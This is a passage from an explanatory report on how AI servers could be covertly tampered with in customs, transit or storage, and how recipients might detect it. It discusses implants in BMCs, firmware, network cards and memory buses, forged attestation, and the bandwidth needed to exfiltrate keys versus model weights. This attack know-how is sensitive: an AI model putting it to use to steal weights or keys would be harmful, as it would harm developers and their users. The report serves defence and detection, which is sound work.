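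Sampling could give officials longer access. All three sets of rules allow customs to take samples for analysis, and the Gulf law lets it use specialized agencies to do this. The Kyoto rules require samples to be as small as possible, but the smallest useful sample of a server might be a whole circuit board. If a laboratory returned the board after it had spent days with technicians the developer didn't know, the cautious choice would be to keep it out of the data center.

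Under the new EU code, customs officers may still examine goods after releasing them, including at the importer's premises. The developer is in a much better position by then, because its own staff and cameras are in the building.

### Why storage is riskier than an examination

Servers are probably more exposed to covert tampering in customs storage than during the formal examination, even though the examination is when officials open the crate. An examination usually has a witness from the importer's side and leaves a record. A crate in storage may go days without either, and customs controls who can enter the building.

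People who wanted to alter a server would need customs to let them into the warehouse and keep everyone else out, but they would not need an official examination. The NSA believed that Soviet technicians bugged American typewriters this way.

Customs records would show little about such a visit. Manifests and stock accounts list packages, and the Gulf rules on missing goods depend on how a package looked from the outside. If a package appeared to be in proper condition when it entered the warehouse and later came under suspicion, the warehouse operator is responsible for "any shortage or switching". But if someone altered a server's firmware and closed the crate carefully, no goods would be missing.

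When customs officials open crates, they also make other evidence harder to interpret. A developer that finds cut tape on a crate may be told that customs opened it. That explanation could be true and the opening innocent, but the developer still wouldn't know what was done inside the crate.

Tampering at customs has practical limits, because airport warehouses are busy and full of cameras, and a private operator's staff might notice strangers working on a $4 million rack. An intelligence service would have to let the staff in on the secret, deceive them or move the rack elsewhere. A government can do any of these more easily than a criminal, but each one increases the risk of a leak.

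### Diplomatic bags and data embassies

International law protects some government shipments far better than commercial freight. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), the host state may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, and Article 40 requires transit countries to give it the same protection. The convention sets no size limit, so the "bag" can be a crate. It must carry visible marks identifying it as a diplomatic bag, and it may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use.

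A government could send a server to its own embassy in a diplomatic bag, but a private AI developer could not use one to supply a commercial data center. Even equipment for an embassy is not protected if the government sends it as ordinary freight. A separate article of the convention exempts an embassy's official goods from customs duties, but that exemption does not stop customs from holding or opening a crate.

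Consular bags have weaker protection than diplomatic bags, and the rules for them might be a better model for commercial servers. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a host state with serious reason to suspect a bag's contents can ask the sending state to open it in front of the host state's officials. If the sending state refuses, the bag goes back where it came from. A similar rule for AI servers would let the host state keep out goods it distrusted without having unsupervised access to them. No customs service is known to have offered a developer such terms.

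A data embassy is a facility in another country where a government stores data under legal protection similar to an embassy's. The best-known one belongs to Estonia, which signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important state databases there. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

That protection applies to the premises, so it does not cover a server still in an airport warehouse. The gap matters less between these two countries than it would elsewhere, since both are in the EU. The new EU code presumes that goods inside the EU have the status of EU goods, so a server bought in Estonia can normally travel to Luxembourg without customs clearance. But a server built in Taiwan had to clear customs when it first entered the EU, probably as ordinary commercial freight.

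Estonia might be able to send especially sensitive hardware to Luxembourg as a diplomatic bag, although Luxembourg could question whether a data center server is an article for official diplomatic use. A developer wanting similar treatment in a Gulf state would need an agreement with that government that covered the hardware's journey as well as the data center.

### American trackers in AI servers

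In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips to catch people diverting them to China in breach of American export controls. They targeted only shipments under investigation. The Citizen carries a full version of the report, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others who worked in the server supply chain said they were aware of it. The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the supply-chain sources said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging and others inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, from Dell and Supermicro servers.

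All of these sources are anonymous, but court records offer some support for them. An affidavit in a US smuggling case quotes an alleged co-conspirator's message to one of the defendants, Yang Shiwei, about servers with Nvidia's H200 chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it." The message shows that smugglers took the possibility seriously, but it does not prove that those servers contained a tracker. Two resellers in China also told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted servers for trackers. heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* adds that resellers in Asia remove the devices before sending the hardware on.

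The sources did not know who installed the trackers or where on the route, so it is unclear whether agents intercepted the goods or worked with a company before the goods left. One source said agents sometimes act on administrative approval and sometimes get a judge's warrant. A company that is not under investigation may know about the tracker and agree to it, but agents can also install one without telling the company. Dell said it was "not aware of a US Government initiative" to put trackers in its shipments, and Supermicro declined to comment on any tracking by the authorities. In another version of the report, The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

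In an older case, from 1985, the US Customs Service used a search warrant to intercept a crate from Hughes Aircraft at an airport in Houston, and installed a tracking device. The crate was leaving the United States, and customs used its position at the border to intercept it. Reuters found the case in a court decision, so the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the AI shipments.

If agents opened Dell's servers in transit, they did nearly everything an interdiction requires. But nothing in the report suggests that the trackers were connected to the servers' circuits. A tracker needs only a battery, an antenna and enough space to fit. It transmits the server's location but can't read the data on it.

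Adding an implant to a motherboard or rewriting its firmware would take more preparation than hiding a tracker, and the implant or new firmware would have to keep working without disturbing the server. The trackers are therefore strong evidence that someone had access to the servers, but only weak evidence of anything more. Smugglers have found some of the trackers, but this is little evidence that a buyer could easily find an implant, because a smartphone-sized object is far easier to notice than a changed chip.

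### The seizures in Malaysia

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The shipper had falsely declared them as electric components, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The servers were in transit between two Asian countries, which officials did not name, without the permit that Malaysia requires.

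Malaysia introduced the permit in 2025 under pressure from the United States, which wanted to stop chips of American origin from reaching China through third countries. It covers both exports and goods that only pass through the country. Customs linked the shipment to a group behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June 2026, when officers seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total value of the chips seized in the linked cases at $25 million.

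The servers were not meant for a Malaysian buyer. A free trade zone is outside the normal system of import duties, but customs still has authority there. Officers inspected the shipment, identified the servers and kept them, despite a false description on the paperwork. It is unclear whether they found the servers through a tip, a scan or an ordinary check.

Malaysia announced the October seizure 13 days after the inspection, so customs had the servers for at least that long. A seizure is a bad way to tamper with equipment secretly, because the owner knows the equipment was taken. The Kyoto rules require customs to give the person concerned a document listing the goods and the reason for taking them. There is no sign that Malaysian officials altered anything, and they had an obvious law enforcement reason for the seizure.

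A quiet detention would be more worrying for a legitimate developer. If customs held a rack for a week over a suspected permit problem, then apologized and released it, the developer would have no grounds to accuse anyone but would still have to decide whether to trust the machine. The World Trade Organization's agreement on trade procedures requires customs to tell the carrier or importer promptly when it detains goods for inspection, so the developer should at least learn of the delay if the carrier passes the message on.

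### China's inquiry into the H20

China has been suspicious of American chips too. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips might contain backdoors for remote access or control. Nvidia had developed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with US limits on sales to China. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes the allegation as one of secret tracking, and heise online also mentions kill switches, which could disable a chip remotely. Nvidia denied all of this, and its head of security, David Reber Jr., published a rebuttal.

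The regulator had some reason to ask, because American lawmakers had introduced a bill in May to make chipmakers verify where their products were, and the White House also wanted location verification. But a proposal for future chips is not evidence about chips already on sale, and none of these reports cites a technical finding by the regulator. The inquiry also gave China a way to put pressure on Nvidia during a trade dispute.

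China was asking about features built into a chip that Nvidia could legally sell there, while the trackers Reuters reported in August were separate devices added to shipments of restricted chips. Proof of one would not establish the other, although heise online suggested when the news came out that China's suspicions might have had some basis. Either would give a Chinese buyer reason to distrust a server that Americans had handled.

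In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licenses for selling the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. One condition was that the chips first stop at an independent laboratory in the United States for tests to confirm their performance. The rule did not create a general testing requirement for exports to friendly host states.

The tests' stated purpose is to check that the chips are no more capable than the license allows. There is no evidence that anyone has used the tests to tamper with the chips. But the rule routes chips made in Taiwan through another country and another company, which has a legal reason to unpack them and switch them on. This would be a very good opportunity for covert tampering, and a Chinese buyer could not practically supervise the laboratory.

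### Exporting, transit and host states

Both the exporting state and the host state have an opportunity to tamper with servers at customs, because the Kyoto rules put goods under customs control when they leave a country as well as when they enter one. The exporting state can also use its own courts and police, and need not keep the operation secret from a foreign government. Developers who worry about a data center abroad tend to think first of the host state, whose customs service handles the rack last and whose officials may have access to the building for years.

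A transit state has more time with a rack that waits in a warehouse for the rest of an order than with one that only changes planes. Under the Gulf law, the authorities can also specify the route goods in transit must take across the country. The developer may have no importer there and nobody to attend an examination.

There is more public evidence of exporting and transit states interfering with AI servers than of host states doing so. The United States, as the exporting state, reportedly hid devices in servers, and Malaysia, as a transit state, opened and seized them. China questioned a supplier about its chips, but there is no public case of a host state altering an AI server at its border. This difference may partly reflect who gets caught or talks to reporters. American investigations end in court and Malaysian customs holds press conferences, while a successful intelligence operation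 in a host state would lead to neither a court case nor a press conference.

Good relations with a government make it less likely to want to tamper with a developer's servers, but no less able to. Customs services also cooperate under the Kyoto rules, so a friendly country might hold a shipment at another government's request without knowing the real reason. It is unclear whether the country where the NSA intercepted the Chinese manufacturer's order knew about the operation.

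The developer may not know which countries will have access to its servers, because the freight forwarder may settle the final route only a few days before the flight. Some Taiwanese freight detours through mainland China, which would put a rack within reach of Chinese customs although neither the seller nor the buyer is there.

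## What could an implant in a GPU server or network switch achieve?

An implant could steal passwords and cryptographic keys, sabotage a server or give attackers a way into the rest of the data center. It could also copy model weights, but their size would make them much harder to get out of the building than a key. Attackers would most likely use an implant as a foothold, as the NSA did with the beacon that let it explore Syria's phone networks.

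What an implant could achieve depends largely on which component the attacker controls. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that servers have "dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components". The table lists the main components in a GPU rack.

| Component | What control of it would mainly allow | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Remote access, changes to other firmware, sabotage | It is usually on a separate management network |
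| Host firmware | Theft of passwords and keys, control of the operating system | Secure boot may reject altered firmware |
| Network card or data processing unit | Reading data and sending it out | Encryption of memory and traffic |
| Memory bus | Theft of keys from the main processor's memory | An added part must fit beside the memory |
| GPU | Reading weights and prompts, corrupting results | The chip and its firmware are hard to alter |
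| Switch | Copying or disrupting traffic from many machines | Encryption of traffic |
| Power supply | Shutdown or physical damage | It handles almost no data |

### The baseboard management controller

The BMC is probably the most useful part for an intruder to control. It can change the settings of the server's main firmware, install firmware updates and control how the server starts (Guo and Tomlinson, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST draft, 2026). An intruder could use these powers to plant malicious software on the main computer, which handles the weights.

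BMCs connect to a management network, separate from the one that carries the AI work. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that a compromise of that network can spread across a cluster. Someone who altered one server in transit might therefore reach other servers in the cluster that had not been altered.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in BMC software made by AMI. According to SecurityWeek, this software is in millions of devices, including some from Nvidia, Dell and HPE. An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface, over a network or from the server itself, could take full control without a password. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the HPE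 Cray XD670, a GPU server.

The company warned that an attacker could make a server restart endlessly or damage it by raising its voltage. Malicious commands might also force every other BMC on the same management network to keep restarting. An internet search found about 1,000 exposed systems that might have this flaw or an earlier one.

Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but CISA's listing is independent evidence that someone was carrying them out. The alert does not identify the attackers or victims, or suggest that interdiction was involved.

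An attacker could exploit the AMI flaw with access to an interface, without touching the machine. The flaw shows how valuable control of a BMC is, but it also gives an attacker a reason not to tamper with a shipment. Eclypsium says new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, and Trammell Hudson told The Intercept that many systems never receive an update after they ship. A server with a known flaw could give an intruder the same access as an implant, with no foreign part or altered code to find.

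A 2019 experiment by Eclypsium is closer to interdiction. It showed that someone who rented a whole physical server from a cloud company could leave malicious BMC firmware on it that would still be there when the next customer took over. The buyer of an intercepted server would be in that customer's position.

The Supermicro flaws disclosed in September 2025 matter more for a machine altered before delivery, because they undermined the checks meant to catch altered firmware. *Broken Trust*, by Ivanov (2025) of the firmware security company Binarly, described two ways to make a Supermicro BMC accept malicious firmware as validly signed. An attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, but could then install firmware that survived restarts and gave control of the main operating system.

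On one motherboard, the attack also bypassed the BMC's root of trust. Ivanov found that this feature checked only the first part of the BMC's start-up process, so altered code could run in a later part. A buyer could have turned the protection on and seen the server start normally even though it had malicious firmware.

One of the two flaws bypassed an earlier fix, and Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that Supermicro released working patches in January 2026, a year after the first disclosure. As a further precaution, Ivanov recommended that the company replace its signing keys, which it had not done.

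There is no public sign that anyone used these flaws in a real attack. CISA's assessment in the record for one of them, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". The flaws are not evidence for Bloomberg's story, since they were mistakes in Supermicro's own code and involved no added chip.

### Host firmware and confidential computing

The host firmware, usually called UEFI, starts the main processor and loads the operating system. Malicious code in this firmware could change the operating system as it loads, then collect the passwords and keys the server uses.

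Stolen credentials could be more useful to an attacker than anything stored on the server. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let work resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation calls a checkpoint a portable copy of the model. A server with permission to read the checkpoint store could expose the whole model, even if it held only a small part of the weights in memory.

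Confidential computing can limit what an intruder gets from a compromised server by keeping a customer's data encrypted in memory, with keys that the server's operating system never has. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, this protection covers weights and prompts in the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the system passes attestation, a check of a signed report on its identity and software.

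### Network cards and switches

A network card has access to a server's data and a network connection for sending it elsewhere. The US intelligence wiki Intellipedia described network cards as "well-positioned to plant malware and exfiltrate information", according to The Intercept. In AI data centers, these cards often move data directly between the memories of different machines without involving the main processors, so the operating system might not detect a malicious transfer.

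Some servers use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors that takes over work such as storage and security. A compromised DPU could interfere with the checks it is meant to perform. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that so few companies make these parts for AI systems that buyers have little leverage over how they are built.

A switch handles traffic from many machines, so altering one could be more useful to an attacker than altering a single server. The altered switch could copy unencrypted weights as servers load them from storage. Even if the weights were encrypted, the attacker could see which machines were communicating and how much data they sent, and could delay or block their messages.

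GPU racks contain a second type of switch, which connects the GPUs so they can work on one model together. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, reports that a customer renting part of a shared system can use attestation to verify the processor and the GPUs, but not how these switches route data or which software manages them. The links between GPUs are encrypted in confidential computing mode, so this gap probably matters more for sabotage than for data theft.

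### Three attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus carries data between the main processor and its memory modules. Confidential computing encrypts this data, so recording the signals should not reveal it. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that got around the encryption by placing an interposer between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it required | What the researchers obtained |
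|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Brief physical access | Protected data on Intel systems and a way to defeat AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and an altered operating system kernel | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

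Battering RAM is the attack closest to an implant that someone could add in transit. According to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, its interposer can stay inactive while the computer starts and checks itself. When the attacker later switches it on, it redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers named shipping as one point at which someone could tamper with memory modules.

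The Battering RAM interposer is a small circuit board that an inspector could see. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, said the attack could leave no trace, but that can only be true of the software. The attack also works only with DDR4, which is older than the memory in most current AI servers, although the researchers expected that a more advanced version could work with DDR5.

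The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only recorded the signals. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited a weakness in the encryption that makes the same data look the same each time it is written to the same place in memory. They worked out what certain known values looked like when encrypted, then watched for them on the bus while the processor was using a secret key. They recovered the key from the matches. In the earlier WireTap attack, researchers slowed the memory traffic down to record it (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*).

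An interdictor could not simply have left the TEE.fail equipment inside a delivered server. The equipment included a logic analyzer, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals. It could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight memory modules for this kind of protection, so the researchers had to alter the kernel, the core of the operating system, to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. A developer would normally install its own operating system after delivery, so an interdictor would also need a way to compromise that operating system.

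However, an interdictor might not have to leave anything in the server if they could extract its attestation key during a stop in a warehouse. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail, which can extract such keys, as a three-minute attack. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen key to forge attestation reports, and passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while running the work without protection. A dishonest data center operator could use the same method to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Nobody is known to have used this attack on an intercepted server.

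The attacks would not work on every part of an AI rack. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a GPU's high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. The researchers tested the attacks only on Intel and AMD processors, while GB200 racks use Nvidia's own processors, whose memory does not plug into slots.

Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products are not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position. Both in effect leave physical security to the data center operator, who can't guard a server that is still in an airport warehouse. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

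Sometimes an attacker doesn't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older server line, use to derive their attestation keys.

### GPUs and power supplies

Control of a GPU would be the most direct way to read the weights, because the chip has to calculate with their actual values. It would also expose users' prompts and the model's answers. An Intellipedia page from about 2012, when graphics cards were still mainly for graphics, described a very different use. It said a GPU was "well positioned to scan the computer's screen for sensitive information".

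An interdictor would have to bypass the GPU's own checks to change its firmware. No implant in a data center GPU is publicly known. An interdictor could in principle replace the whole GPU with a doctored one, but few organizations could build a convincing substitute that ran at full speed.

Sabotage might be easier than theft. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed GPU memory and made a model substantially less accurate. They also describe a natural problem called silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Large data centers have hardware failures every day, sometimes every hour, so engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary defect. But engineers already test for defects because they are so common, and might remove the altered machine before it did much harm.

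A doctored power supply could do physical damage, even though it handles almost no data. Intellipedia warned that one could destroy itself, damage the motherboard or start a fire. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based partly on interviews with experts, says attackers could also tamper with cables and cooling equipment before installation. One broken server would hardly matter to a company with thousands of them. A fault in the power or cooling of a whole rack would matter more, and many altered racks failing on the same day could interrupt a training run.

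Power supplies may reveal some secrets indirectly, because a chip's power use varies slightly with the calculations it performs. An attacker who measures this variation can sometimes work out an encryption key. IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, but that outsiders find this hard to test because the designs are secret.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

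IAPS describes the weights of frontier models as terabyte-scale. A model with a trillion weights would take up one terabyte if each weight used eight bits, a format that Guo and Tomlinson say is increasingly common. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time needed to send it, in seconds, is 8 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Connection speed | One 32-byte key | One terabyte of weights |
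|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit a second | About a quarter of a second | About 250 years |
| 1 megabit a second | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 93 days |
| 10 megabits a second | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 9 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 2 hours |

A thief could halve the amount of data by storing each weight in four bits, usually with some loss of quality. That would cut nine days to about four and a half, but 250 years would only fall to 125. Several implants could each send part of the file, but the attacker would have to get them all into suitable machines, and the total traffic leaving the data center would be the same.

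A 32-byte key is about 31 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights. It might decrypt a stolen file, let an intruder log in as an administrator or sign a forged attestation report. A key is useful only if the attacker can reach what it opens, and only until the owner replaces it. If it opens the store of checkpoints, the thief still has to move a terabyte out of the building, but may be able to do so from a better-connected machine than the one with the implant.

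### Hidden radios and the data center's own network

An implant with its own radio would not need the data center's network, so the developer's network monitoring would not detect it. Some implants in the NSA's 2008 catalogue had radios. The Intercept describes an NSA list of intern projects that included a short-range radio attached to a hard drive and controlled by altered firmware.

A fast radio is hard to hide because it needs more power than a slow one and usually a receiver close by. In a data center, its signal would have to pass through metal cabinets and the building's walls, and the longer it transmitted, the more chances a security team would have to detect it. The KGB's typewriter implants avoided this problem by sending only about 32 bits every two seconds. At that average rate, a 32-byte key would take 16 seconds to send, and a terabyte of model weights would take nearly 16,000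 years.

A radio is therefore much better suited to sending out keys than weights. Somebody also has to place a receiver nearby, which is easier for a host state than for most other attackers. Its government could use a neighboring building or people who work inside the data center, while a transit state that had the server for two days would have to arrange a receiver in another country.

The data center's own network is fast enough to send out model weights, but an implant's traffic can be seen there. The data has to pass through equipment the attacker doesn't own, and it needs a destination. A steady 10 megabits a second is little traffic for a large data center, but it would look odd if a server that should only answer internal requests sent that much to an unfamiliar address for nine days. The management network may offer another way out, but a BMC normally has no reason to send large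 amounts of data.

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with AI traffic, so detection is not certain. Most of that traffic moves between machines inside the building, though, and stolen weights must eventually leave it. Guo and Tomlinson say some high-security data centers limit the speed of their outside connections. A low enough limit would make copying the weights out take months, even if nobody noticed the implant.

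The limit has to be high enough for the data center to do its job. Text answers from a model are small, but training may require large transfers to and from other sites. Guo and Tomlinson therefore consider monitoring essential at the machines that handle these transfers, where a stolen copy of the weights would be least conspicuous. A limit also does almost nothing to protect keys, since a 32-byte key could fit inside a single ordinary message.

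### One altered server among thousands

A company that serves a popular model to the public runs many copies of it at once. A gateway passes each user's request to a suitable server, and all the servers running that model use the same weights. An attacker who wants the weights may therefore need to alter only one of those servers.

A very large model may be split across several servers, each holding only part of the weights. The attacker would then need an implant in every one of those servers, or a way to get the remaining weights from the other servers or from storage. A server in a training cluster may also hold only part of the model, and the weights keep changing until training ends.

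The attacker also needs the altered server to end up in the right place, and the developer may not decide what each machine will do until after delivery. The altered server might run the most valuable model, serve a much smaller one, prepare training data or sit in a storeroom as a spare.

Altering more machines improves the odds that at least one will run the model the attacker wants. If one in five of a developer's servers runs that model, and every server is equally likely to be among them, a single altered server has a 20% chance of running it. With ten altered servers, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because servers from the same rack tend to do the same work and each additional implant adds to the risk of discovery.

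A server stays in use for years, and a developer may load several generations of models onto it. An implant that can reach nothing valuable in its first month could therefore have access to a much better model a year later, if it survives firmware updates and repairs.

These uncertainties favor a small beacon over an implant built for one task. But the beacon would first have to get a message out, and many GPU servers have no direct connection to the internet.

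## Can the recipient tell that hardware was altered?

A recipient can find many kinds of alteration, but usually has to open the machine and know exactly what an unaltered one looks like. No single check is enough, because a method that finds an extra chip may miss altered firmware, and a firmware check may miss the chip.

A spy chip may change a board's appearance, wiring, timing, power use, temperature or impedance (opposition to alternating current), according to Mosavirik, lead author of ScatterVerif, an early electrical test for circuit boards. The table shows which alterations each family of checks can find.

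| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Batteries and other heavy additions | Small chips, altered firmware |
| Visual inspection | Extra or poorly matched parts | Lookalikes, hidden parts, altered firmware |
| X-ray | Parts inside or beneath others | Lookalike chips, altered firmware |
| Electrical measurement | Added parts that draw power from the board, some replaced chips | Parts that don't use the board's power supply, altered firmware |
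| Firmware comparison | Changed code | Added parts, code the inspector can't read independently |
| Signed parts list and attestation | Missing or swapped parts that can identify themselves, some altered firmware | Parts with no electronic identity, a compromised part that gives the expected answers |

### Weighing, looking and X-raying

Weighing a server is quick but can miss a small added chip. One of the smallest common chip packages measures 2.6 by 2.9 millimeters and weighs about a hundredth of a gram. Two genuine servers can differ in weight by more than that because of their screws, cables or cooling paste.

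Visual inspection works best on careless tampering. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) examined three counterfeit Intel network cards and found two visible clues. The transformer maker's name wasn't embossed, as it should have been, and part of the circuit was a cheaper design. An interdictor could avoid such clues by using a matching part or by hiding an implant under a metal shield. In a liquid-cooled AI server, cooling plates cover the main chips, so an inspector would have to take much of the machine apart to see everything.

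An X-ray can show what is under a chip or between the layers of a board, but it may miss a replacement chip that has the same outline as the original. Zhu and colleagues write that X-ray inspection is expensive and that inspectors may have to remove components first. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* estimates that the most thorough methods, including three-dimensional X-ray imaging and taking a chip apart layer by layer, take days to weeks per device. Some of these methods destroy the device.

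According to the same paper, interpreting images becomes subjective without a trusted reference. The NSA's X-rays of Soviet-bugged typewriters were useful because engineers had ordinary machines for comparison. The 1978 inspection had missed the implants because inspectors X-rayed the wrong parts.

Ordinary acceptance tests check whether a server starts, runs at full speed and gives correct results. A well-designed implant would affect none of these, so the tests would not reveal it.

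### Measuring a board's power network

Nearly every active part on a circuit board draws power from a network of copper, voltage regulators and capacitors. Connecting a new part to this network changes the network's impedance, even when the board is switched off.

An inspector can measure the change in a board's impedance with a vector network analyzer, which sends weak signals into the board at many frequencies and records the reflections. If *S* is the ratio of the reflected signal to the sent signal, including any phase shift, and *Z*₀ is the impedance of the instrument's cable, the board's impedance is *Z* = *Z*₀(1 + *S*)/(1 − *S*). The inspector can plot *Z* against frequency and compare the curve with those from genuine boards.

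The curve has peaks and dips where parts of the network resonate. A simple circuit with inductance *L* and capacitance *C* resonates at the frequency *f* = 1/(2π√(*LC*)). If an added part increases the capacitance by 1%, the resonant frequency falls by about 0.5%. A real board has many resonances, so a part that is undetectable at one frequency may be detectable at another.

PDNPulse, the method Zhu and colleagues developed, measures impedance from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz, often from several points on the board. It then calculates the Fréchet distance between two boards' impedance curves, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back. PDNPulse flags a board if its distance from genuine boards is much larger than the usual distance between genuine boards.

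The researchers tested 76 boards of seven designs.

| Board | Boards tested | Difference to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom development board | 4 | Three added parts, switched in and out, including a microcontroller and a resistor | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Small chips added at three places | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Main chip replaced with a recycled one | All detected, no false alarms |
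| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Main chip replaced with a recycled one | Errors when using a single threshold |
| MSI H310M PC motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | A different transistor | All distinguished |
| Intel I350-T4 network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Counterfeit card | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Copies with the same layout | All detected, no false alarms |

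None of these was a full server. The closest was the PC motherboard, which has hundreds of components and more than 30 voltage domains (sections of the power network that each have their own regulator). The researchers measured only one of these domains.

Only the first two designs contained the kind of extra chip an interdictor might add. The custom board gave the cleaner test because the researchers could measure the same board with and without each part. The altered Arduino Due boards were manufactured with the extra chips already in the design, so the chips were not the only difference between them and the genuine boards.

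The groups were also small. If a test wrongly flagged 45% of genuine boards, five genuine boards would still all pass about 5% of the time. The absence of false alarms among five boards is therefore weak evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag boards in a delivery of thousands.

Accuracy also depends on where the inspector measures. On the Arduino Due, a single measurement point gave between 62% and 91% accuracy, depending on its position, while any four points gave 100%. Zhu and colleagues simulated a microcontroller placed next to some of the capacitors that steady a board's voltage. A single measurement point elsewhere on the board gave at best 52.3% accuracy, which is close to chance. Measuring between two points on either side of the chip worked better, but accuracy fell to 59.3% when the points were at opposite ends of the network. Doubling the number of capacitors made detection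 even harder.

This suggests that PDNPulse would work less well on AI servers, whose boards need many capacitors because their processors draw large, rapidly changing currents. It might still work on a GPU server if inspectors measured enough points, but the published results don't show how many they would need.

### Newer experiments

*There's Waldo* (2025), which shares some researchers with ScatterVerif, aims to identify the altered component as well as detect the change. The researchers altered circuit boards in various ways, measured their impedance and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier was right 96.7% of the time, and the researchers could tell which frequencies most influenced each decision. The accuracy figure doesn't separate missed alterations from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a buyer.

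Another approach uses radio waves to check a whole computer. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) placed two antennas inside a working desktop computer. Waves travelling between the antennas bounce off everything in the case, so moving or adding an object changes the signal. To test this, a robot lowered a needle 0.3 millimeters thick to a depth of 20 millimeters through holes in the lid at 250 positions.

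With a radio band 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle at every position. With a band of only 20 megahertz, which would more easily comply with radio regulations, it missed 77.2% of the insertions. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the largest change they measured without the needle, which ruled out false alarms in the test, but a temperature change or a vibrating fan might exceed that threshold on another day. They also fitted a panel that changes how waves reflect inside the case. At one frequency, the system missed between 36% and 70% of insertions, depending on the panel's setting.

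An earlier study that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues cite used an entire standard 19-inch rack server. It tested whether the system could detect someone probing the machine, not whether it could find a chip soldered to the board in transit.

Zhu and colleagues consider radio methods unsuitable for detecting supply-chain tampering because these methods need a metal case around the system. This requirement is a problem for a bare board, but a finished server already has a case. Its maker could install antennas, record the radio signal before shipping and let the buyer repeat the measurement. The main difficulty would be distinguishing an implant from a cable that had moved in transit.

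### Why reference units are hard to obtain

Most physical checks need an unaltered reference unit. Another server from the same delivery isn't a reliable reference, because someone may have altered it too. Comparing the delivered machines with one another might still reveal the altered ones if there are only a few, but if all of them were altered, they could look the same.

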